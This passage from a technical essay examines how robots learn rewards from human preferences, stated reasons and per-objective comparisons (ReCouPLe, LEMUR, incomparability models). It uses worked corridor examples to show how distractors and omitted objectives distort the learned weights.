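An accuracy of 5.3 percent means the model almost always preferred the wrong cube, as it would if it relied on colour. Training on four tasks helped even without reasons, because the link between colour and size differed between tasks. Adding reasons improved accuracy much further. Hwang and colleagues' tables don't include ReCouPLe trained on a single task, so they don't show how much reasons help when colour predicts the preferred cube throughout the training data.

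Removing the constraint on the rest of the reward lowered average accuracy after the swap from 87.2 to 72.6 percent with two tasks and from 87.8 to 74.5 percent with four. Increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised accuracy on Pick from 73.3 to 91.3 percent with ReCouPLe-EC, but only from 57.3 to 69.3 percent with preferences alone from both tasks.

With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, ReCouPLe-EC still reached 78.3 percent accuracy on Pick and 94.0 percent on Place. In a separate test, replacing the single sentence with 16 paraphrases raised its accuracy from 82.0 to 86.7 percent on Pick and from 94.0 to 96.7 percent on Place. Robots trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also generally succeeded more often after the swap than robots trained on the other learned rewards.

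### Several reasons at once

Colour is only a distractor, so the colour-swap test doesn't show whether a stated reason can divide credit between two things the person cares about.

Hwang and colleagues came closer with simulated pushing and lifting tasks whose true rewards have several components. They calculated how much each component contributed to the preference and drew one at random as the stated reason, with larger contributions more likely to be drawn. If clearance contributed 2 points and progress 1, for example, they would give clearance as the reason 73 percent of the time and progress 27 percent, so either reason would be true but incomplete.

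They trained on three tasks, with 2,000 comparisons each, and tested the reward on a fourth, Pick-Place, without any new preferences:

| Method | Push | Push-Wall | Pick-Place-Wall | Pick-Place (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 87.3% | 89.3% | 57.7% | 54.7% |
| Extra score for the reason | 87.0% | 90.0% | 64.7% | 55.3% |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 86.3% | 84.3% | 65.0% | 66.3% |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 89.3% | 82.3% | 65.7% | 62.7% |

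Both variants did better on the new task, as did the policies trained on their rewards. Hwang and colleagues report up to twice the performance of the other methods. But the test set had only 100 comparisons per task, and both variants were less accurate on Push-Wall than preferences alone. Accuracy also doesn't show how much each component contributed to the reward.

A further test added a misleading background colour to Push and Push-Wall while keeping four or five possible reasons per task. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds, training on preferences from a single task gave correct results only 23.3 percent of the time on Push and 11.3 percent on Push-Wall. Training on preferences from both tasks raised these figures to 36.7 and 22.7 percent, while ReCouPLe-EC reached 71.3 and 76.0 percent and ReCouPLe-IC reached 79.3 and 90.0 percent. ReCouPLe can therefore resist a distractor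 when the reasons vary, but this test covered only a distractor that the simulated person did not care about.

The corridor shows what could go wrong with two real objectives. Suppose ReCouPLe's projection isolates clearance perfectly, and the person prefers Y to X "because it kept away from people". Y is 3 ahead on clearance, and the choice probability corresponds to a reward difference of 3. The reason loss uses clearance alone, so it fits

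3w_c = 3, or w_c = 1.

The true weight is 2. Clearance contributed 6 points, but Y lost 3 points on progress, which the reason loss leaves out. If Y had instead been 1 ahead on both objectives, the same calculation would give w_c = 3. This is the same omitted-variable bias that affected the learner that could not observe progress. Naming an objective on which the preferred trajectory is better prevents the weight's sign from reversing, but it doesn't determine the weight's size.

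ReCouPLe-EC adds another error because it penalises any difference in reward that comes from progress. For X and Y, the penalty is 9w_p², which is smallest when progress has zero weight. ReCouPLe-IC allows the true weights for this pair, because clearance favours Y by 6 and progress favours X by 3. Hwang and colleagues recommend ReCouPLe-IC when many reasons are plausible, and acknowledge that the equality constraint in ReCouPLe-EC can penalise legitimate differences.

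### Can people say why they chose?

All of Hwang and colleagues' reasons came from a program that knew the true reward. People may leave out a reason, or give one that had no influence on their choice. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, which Wu summarises, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. They described differences in the stockings instead.

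Wu looked for a similar effect in the kind of comparison used to train language models. Fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot replies and explained their choices. In four trials per person, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice the swap in 91 percent of these 200 trials. Some justified the swapped reply in detail, while others gave reasons that fitted their original choice or were too vague to match to either reply. These explanations were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write, so neither length nor writing time would help a designer filter them out.

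The swap makes this an extreme test. The participants did not see the two replies side by side and had no personal stake in the text. They agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time, so many of their preferences may have been weak. Someone who watches a robot nearly hit a person may have a much clearer reason for their preference. Wu's result shows that people can give a convincing reason that did not determine their choice, but it doesn't show how often they do so when they judge robots.

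When a reason is missing, ReCouPLe falls back on the ordinary preference loss, but a false reason makes it attribute the choice to the wrong feature. Hwang and colleagues tested missing and reworded reasons but not false ones, and they list unreliable reasons as a limitation.

Even an honest and complete reason may refer to something the program cannot use. If comfort is missing from PREDILECT's feature list, GPT-4 may leave out a complaint about jerky movements or assign it to speed. Peng and colleagues' program can swap only the features on its list, so an unlisted distractor such as sunlight stays with the preferred trajectory in every copy. ReCouPLe accepts any sentence, but its trajectory network still has to find the corresponding feature in the robot's observations. If the feature isn't there, the network can reduce the reason loss only by using something else that accompanied the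 choice.

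## Does learning a separate reward for each objective remove the confusion?

A stated reason usually names only one objective. A program could instead ask the person to compare trajectories X and Y on each objective, and the person might answer "X on progress, Y on clearance". The program can then fit one reward model to the progress answers and another to the clearance answers. *Projection Optimization* claims that people find such questions easier than making one overall judgement, and gives the example of comparing two academic papers on novelty, clarity and correctness.

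The progress model no longer uses the overall answer "Y", which clearance determined. This removes one way the learner could penalise progress, but another remains.

### One objective can be a distractor for another

If the designer gives each reward model only a score for its own objective, neither model can learn to reward the other objective by mistake. But people turn to preference learning because they can't write such scores down, so each model usually receives the robot's whole state.

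Suppose both models receive progress and clearance as inputs, and all their weights start at zero. The person says that X is better than Y on progress. X is 3 higher on progress and 3 lower on clearance, so the first gradient step raises the progress model's weight on progress and lowers its weight on clearance by the same amount. The progress model now gives a higher reward for being close to people. Similarly, the clearance model gives a higher reward for being slow, because Y had more clearance but was slower.

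In proportion, the progress model has weights (1, −1) and the clearance model has (−1, 1). If the designer adds them and counts clearance twice, as the person does, the result is

(1, −1) + 2·(−1, 1) = (−1, 1).

The combined reward penalises progress, just as the single reward model did after its first step on the overall answer.

Other pairs can correct this only if they vary the objectives separately. In the early comparisons, progress and clearance rose together by the same amount, so the person gave the same answer to both questions every time and the two models learned from identical labels. If the answers on each objective follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the score as the reward, both models end up with weights of (0.5, 0.5), and neither distinguishes X from Y.

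Adding the pair X and Y settles the matter if the learner has exact choice probabilities. For the progress model, the two kinds of pair give

w_p + w_c = 1 and −3w_p + 3w_c = −3,

so its weights are (1, 0). The clearance model gets (0, 1) in the same way. But the same two kinds of pair would also have revealed the weights (1, 2) from overall preferences alone. In this example, asking about each objective doesn't reduce the variety of pairs that the learner needs. It does give the learner up to two bits per pair instead of one, which helps when each question has only one answer.

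Gradient starvation can also persist when each objective has its own reward model. In the earlier example, the preferred trajectory always scored much higher on progress and slightly higher on clearance. A person judging clearance alone would pick the same trajectory from each pair, so a clearance model that receives both scores still relies mostly on progress.

Learning separate rewards also doesn't remove distractors that belong to no objective. If the robot mostly keeps its distance when there is sunlight on the floor, the answers about clearance favour sunlit trajectories, and the clearance model may reward sunlight. Several failures in the controlled robot experiments arose within a single objective. In Feeding, for example, asking separately about distance to the mouth would not have supplied the missing trajectories in which the spoon overshoots the mouth.

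### A hidden objective spoils one reward instead of all of them

When the learner could observe clearance but not progress, it gave clearance a weight of −2, although the person's weight was +2. The data were pairs like X′ and Y′, where Y′ scores 4 higher on progress and 1 lower on clearance.

Asking about each objective separately helps here. The person says X′ is better on clearance, so the clearance model fits −1 · w_c = −1 and gets w_c = 1. The sign is right because progress did not influence that answer.

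The progress model also has only clearance to work with. It has to explain a lead of 4 for Y′ with a change of −1 in clearance, so it fits a weight of −4. With the person's own weights, the combined reward for each unit of clearance is

1·(−4) + 2·1 = −2.

That is the same wrong number as before, but the error is now entirely in the progress model. An engineer who knows that the robot has no sensor for progress can discard that model and keep the clearance model, which is correct. With a single reward model, the engineer would have to discard what it had learned about clearance too.

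### The missing exchange rate

Suppose the designer has solved all of these problems, and the two models return exactly p and c. These rewards sum to 4 for both X and Y, yet the person picks Y 95 percent of the time. Someone who cared twice as much about progress as about clearance would have given the same per-objective answers, so the designer can't recover this person's 1 to 2 weighting of progress and clearance from those answers.

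Under the Bradley-Terry model, the size of each learned reward reflects how reliably the person can tell two trajectories apart on that objective, not how much the objective matters to them. If the person judges progress precisely and clearance only vaguely, the learned rewards might be 3p and 0.5c. Adding them gives X a total of 12 and Y a total of 4.5, so the robot would pass too close to people because the person judged clearance poorly.

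The exchange rate has to come from overall preferences or from somebody's decision. With k objectives there are k − 1 ratios to find, far fewer than the thousands of weights in a neural network. A sensible approach would be to learn the scores from per-objective answers and the ratios from a smaller number of overall answers. The mushroom experiments with feature preferences used both kinds of answer in one loss.

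Language model developers have often fixed the weights themselves instead. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) trains separate preference models for principles such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness, using feedback from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and combines their outputs into one reward. The way they are combined determines how much conciseness makes up for a factual error, and the comparisons on each principle can't be used to check whether that trade-off is right.

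A weighted sum also rules out some compromises, such as the policy scoring (1.5, 1.5) in the earlier example. *Projection Optimization* makes this objection to nearly all earlier work on per-objective preferences. Separate rewards let a designer use a different rule, such as maximising the smaller score, but that rule needs the scores to be on a common scale. If the learned rewards are 3p and 0.5c, a trajectory with 2 units of each objective scores 6 and 1, so the rule would favour raising clearance even though the two are balanced.

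Training on correct rewards with correct weights can still make one objective worse. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, found this in language models across the standard ways of combining rewards, though its severity depended strongly on the model. They derive that, for a small training step, an objective improves if its reward has a positive covariance with the combined score.

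In the corridor, the combined score is p + 2c. Suppose progress and clearance each have a variance of 1 across the robot's current trajectories and a correlation of −0.8. The two covariances are

for progress: 1 + 2·(−0.8) = −0.6

for clearance: −0.8 + 2·1 = 1.2.

Training raises clearance and lowers progress, even though progress has a positive weight. A person who values clearance twice as much as progress may want that trade-off, so a falling score on one objective isn't evidence that a reward model has credited the wrong feature.

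### Questions with the weights attached

A program can learn a separate score for each objective by telling the person how much each one should count and asking for an overall judgement on that basis. It doesn't have to ask about one objective at a time. According to Drago and colleagues, *Preference-based Multi-Objective* works this way, with the agent supplying the weights.

The corridor shows why the method works. Ask about X and Y twice, once with a weight of 0.6 on progress and 0.4 on clearance, and once with the weights reversed. Write a for Y's lead on progress and b for its lead on clearance. If the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, the person picks Y about 35 percent of the time in the first case and 65 percent in the second. The logarithms of the odds are −0.6 and 0.6, so

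0.6a + 0.4b = −0.6

0.4a + 0.6b = 0.6.

The solution is a = −3 and b = 3, which are the true differences. Neither question was about progress or clearance alone, but together they are enough to solve for each.

A learner that recovers the separate scores can work out the best policy for any weights. Training one policy for each of many weightings then finds the policies on the Pareto front that are best for some weighting. It misses compromises like (1.5, 1.5), which are not best for any weighting.

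The method assumes that a person can judge a pair "as if progress counted for 60 percent". A scripted teacher does this exactly, because it only calculates a sum. It is much less clear whether people can do it, and if they use their own weights instead, the learner will attribute their answers to the wrong weights. In the example, a person who always used weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would pick Y half the time in both cases. The learner would conclude that a and b are zero and that X and Y are equally good on both objectives.

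### LEMUR and its baselines

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to several teachers who disagree. Each teacher's overall judgement is a weighted sum of hidden rewards. In MO-Cheetah, a multi-objective version of the running robot, one teacher weights speed at 0.6 and low energy use at 0.4, and the other reverses these weights. Each "objective" in LEMUR is therefore a teacher, and every label still mixes speed with energy use.

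The algorithm has four steps:

1. The robot explores before anyone answers a question. It earns a reward for reaching states far from those it has already stored.
2. The program draws pairs of segments from this exploration data and asks each teacher about them, varying that teacher's weights slightly from question to question. It fits one reward model per teacher. The model outputs a number for each hidden reward, and the weighted sum of these numbers predicts the answer.
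3. The program recalculates the rewards of all the robot's stored experience with the updated models.
4. Six policies train on different weightings of the teachers' rewards and learn from one another's experience. The program then returns to the second step.

Scripted teachers answered the questions in the main experiments, and the researchers averaged the results over five random seeds. They measured how well each method served each teacher, using the teacher's true reward. Four of the methods differ in two useful ways:

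| Method | Reward models | Policies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | One for both teachers | 1 | No real progress |
| Utilitarian | One per teacher, averaged | 1 | No real progress |
| PbMORL | One for both teachers | 6 | Better, but mostly behind LEMUR |
| LEMUR | One per teacher | 6 | Closest to training on the true rewards |

PbMORL is the method from *Preference-based Multi-Objective*. All four methods use the same exploration data, reward model design and number of answers, so LEMUR's advantage doesn't come from extra labels.

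The closest test of separate rewards with a single policy is the comparison between Naive and Utilitarian, which shows no visible benefit. PbMORL, which used one reward model and six policies, did better than Utilitarian, which used two reward models and one policy. The number of policies therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of reward models.

The scoring favours methods with several policies, even when every method has a perfect reward. For each teacher, Adikari and colleagues report the best return that any of a method's policies achieved, which is a fair way to evaluate a set of policies. Suppose the two MO-Cheetah teachers judged the corridor robot, with the same weights on progress and clearance. Trajectory X is worth 2.4 to the first teacher and 1.6 to the second, and Y is worth 1.8 and 2.2. A method with a policy for each trajectory scores 2.4 and 2.2, which neither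 trajectory achieves alone.

Adikari and colleagues take the failure of Naive and Utilitarian as evidence that combining conflicting rewards into one number harms learning. This is hard to accept for MO-Cheetah, where the two teachers' weights average 0.5 and 0.5, close to what both teachers want. LEMUR's six policies also start from evenly spaced weightings of the teachers, so some of them maximise nearly the same average. If those policies learn and the Utilitarian one doesn't, averaging can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers removed parts of LEMUR one at a time, performance fell most when the policies could no longer share experience, which is a change to the search.

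The fairest test of separate reward models compares LEMUR with PbMORL, since both train six policies. The table gives the hypervolume of each set of policies, meaning how much of the space of possible scores it covers. Higher is better, and the margins are standard deviations.

| Task | LEMUR | PbMORL |
|---|---|---|
| MO-LunarLander (×10⁴) | 1.10 ± 0.03 | 1.09 ± 0.06 |
| MO-Hopper (×10⁶) | 3.67 ± 0.28 | 2.27 ± 0.03 |
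| MO-Cheetah (×10⁷) | 4.86 ± 0.13 | 4.90 ± 0.12 |
| MO-MetaWorld, closing a drawer (×10⁶) | 2.40 ± 0.97 | 3.03 ± 2.25 |

LEMUR was clearly ahead of PbMORL only on the hopping robot. Its policies were more evenly spread on all four tasks, but the variation between seeds was large on most of them. On MO-Cheetah, PbMORL also had lower returns for individual teachers, even though the two methods' hypervolumes were about equal.

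The researchers explain PbMORL's weaker results by saying that a pooled model has to average over conflicting labels. But both teachers weight the same hidden rewards, so a single model that receives the weights with each label could fit both of them. Without the weights, the labels would conflict. The pair X and Y would get 35 percent from one teacher and 65 percent from the other, and the model would predict 50 percent. This would be a problem of hidden context, which is different from crediting the wrong feature.

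In another experiment, which bears more directly on mixed preferences, the researchers replaced each teacher's reward model with three ordinary ones that never received any weights. These models learned from each teacher's overall preferences, which mixed speed and energy use. On MO-Cheetah, the policies still improved steadily for both teachers, though they did somewhat worse and varied more between runs. So in this task a learner could get a usable reward from mixed preferences without separating the objectives.

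The learned rewards matched the true ones more closely in some tasks than in others. Their rank correlation across states was 0.945 for the hopper, 0.710 for the cheetah and 0.520 for the drawer. These figures don't show which features the models relied on, and the experiments didn't include a misleading correlation that later disappeared.

LEMUR used 3,900 answers from each teacher by default. In MO-Cheetah, it learned adequate policies from 260, and it still worked reasonably well when 15 percent of the labels were wrong. Two of the researchers also acted as teachers, each giving 200 answers in under half an hour. One wanted fast running and the other wanted calm, low-effort movement. The resulting policies looked different in the expected ways, but the test involved only two people, both of whom knew the method, so it can't show how others would answer.

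### Letting people decline to choose

Drago and colleagues let the person call two trajectories equal or incomparable, without asking about individual objectives or supplying any weights. The comparisons fully identify only the sum of the objectives, but their model shows what else can be learned from "incomparable" answers.

With two objectives, let a and b be Y's leads on each of them, scaled so that a + b is the overall difference. Each answer gets a score:

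- Y is better: (a + b)/2
- X is better: −(a + b)/2
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ|a − b|/√2 + β

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. The constants α and β set how readily the person calls two trajectories equal or incomparable, and γ sets how sensitive the person is to conflict.

In the corridor, Y's lead on progress is −3 and its lead on clearance, counted double, is 6. With α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the scores are 1.5 for picking Y, −1.5 for picking X, 0.5 for calling the two equal and about 3.2 for saying "incomparable". The person therefore says "incomparable" 79 percent of the time, picks Y 15 percent of the time, calls the two equal 5 percent of the time and picks X 1 percent of the time.

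A learner can use these probabilities to solve for a and b. The odds of Y against X give a + b = 3. Given the constants, the frequency of "incomparable" gives |a − b| = 9. The solutions are (−3, 6) and (6, −3). The learner can therefore identify two opposing objectives and their strengths, but not which one is progress.

It can't learn γ from the comparisons either. If it assumes γ = 1, it infers that |a − b| is 4.5 and that the leads are −0.75 and 3.75. Their sum is still right, so a robot trained on it behaves as the person wants, but the two learned objectives are too similar. If someone later wants a robot that pursues only progress, and puts all the weight on the learned progress objective, the robot will instead optimize a mix of 75 percent true progress and 25 percent the person's doubled clearance.

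Drago and colleagues use this to derive guarantees about the policies. With two objectives, every policy that is best for some weighting of the learned rewards is also best for some weighting of the true ones, though the learned rewards may miss policies that are best only for extreme weightings of the true ones. With three or more objectives, they guarantee Pareto optimality only when the weights are close to equal, and this region shrinks as objectives are added. For three objectives, they also show that outside this region another policy could improve all three at once, but by no more than a quarter of the largest objective's range.

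The local minima that "incomparable" answers can create also weaken the guarantee on the model's predictions. If the program finds the global minimum, the bound on its error in predicting answers shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows. At a local minimum, the bound keeps a term proportional to the share of "incomparable" answers, which are also the answers that contain the information about conflict. For two objectives, the researchers give a procedure that finds the global minimum in reasonable time when the number of features is fixed, but they leave the case of three or more objectives open.

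The designer also has to specify how many objectives there are. Finding the smallest number that explains a set of comparisons is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Bianconi (2025), a thesis by one of the same researchers, defines three models of this kind and tests how well they learn from few answers and from imperfect experts.

### Objectives in people's own words

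Most of these methods need a list of objectives before they ask the person anything. If a comfort problem isn't on the list, the person will either not report it or work it into an answer about something else.

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let annotators name aspects in plain language, such as speed, safety or careful placement, and say which trajectory is better on each. One reward model takes a trajectory and the name of an aspect and returns a reward for that aspect. The researchers then train a policy that takes all these rewards into account.

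On four real and two simulated manipulation tasks, the method outperformed approaches that used sparse rewards or binary overall preferences by 38 percentage points. But the annotators could also give several answers per pair and choose which aspects to judge, and the policy took a different kind of input. Any of these differences could have improved performance without reducing confusion between objectives.

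Sharing one reward model between all aspects also brings back the problem of identical labels. If the careful trajectories in the data are always the slow ones, the trajectories labeled "better on care" are the same ones labeled "worse on speed". The model could then score care by measuring slowness, and a robot told to be careful would move slowly but still drop things.

A language model can also produce the separate labels from a person's written explanation of a choice. It infers which trajectory was better on each objective, and the program then trains one reward function per objective. Marta (2025) argues in *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback* that a single reward can't capture most human goals, and combines a language model's reasoning with pairwise preferences to adapt robots to several objectives. The rewards then depend on how well the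 language model interprets the explanation, as in Holk and colleagues' experiments.

Omissions in the person's explanation may matter more than the language model's misreadings. Suppose the explanation is "Y, because it kept away from people", which doesn't mention progress. If the language model fills the gap with the overall winner, the progress model learns from the false label "Y on progress", which reintroduces the error that separate rewards were supposed to remove. Leaving the label blank is safer, but then the program learns about progress only when someone complains about it.

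### Fewer pairs, and answers that colour one another

Asking about each objective separately takes more answers per pair. With 600 answers, a designer can ask for an overall preference on 600 pairs or for three separate judgements on 200. The 200 pairs cover less of the robot's behaviour, and the learner needs varied behaviour to avoid using one feature as a proxy for another. If most pairs are alike on some objective, asking about it every time wastes effort. A study that gives both methods the same number of pairs doesn't show this drawback, because the per-objective learner then gets three times as many labels.

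People may also let their judgment of one objective affect their rating of another. Someone relieved that the robot stayed clear of everyone may remember the whole trajectory as good and rate its progress too highly. The same effect may contribute to the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following scores in UltraFeedback, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone. Adikari and colleagues note that language-model rewards built from lists of criteria are sensitive to correlations between the criteria and to missing criteria.

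The effect on the robot depends on what does the colouring. Suppose the person's overall impression, u = p + 2c, leaks into every answer at half strength. The progress model learns p + 0.5u and the clearance model learns c + 0.5u. With the person's own weights, the combined reward is

(p + 0.5u) + 2(c + 0.5u) = 2.5u,

which ranks every trajectory correctly. If clearance alone colours the answers about progress, again at half strength, the progress model learns p + 0.5c. The combined reward becomes p + 2.5c, and the robot keeps further away from people than it should.

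Even the harmless case gives the wrong reward when someone changes the weights. A new user who values the two objectives equally should get a reward proportional to p + c. Adding the two coloured models gives 2p + 3c, so the first person's preference for clearance carries over to a user who doesn't share it.
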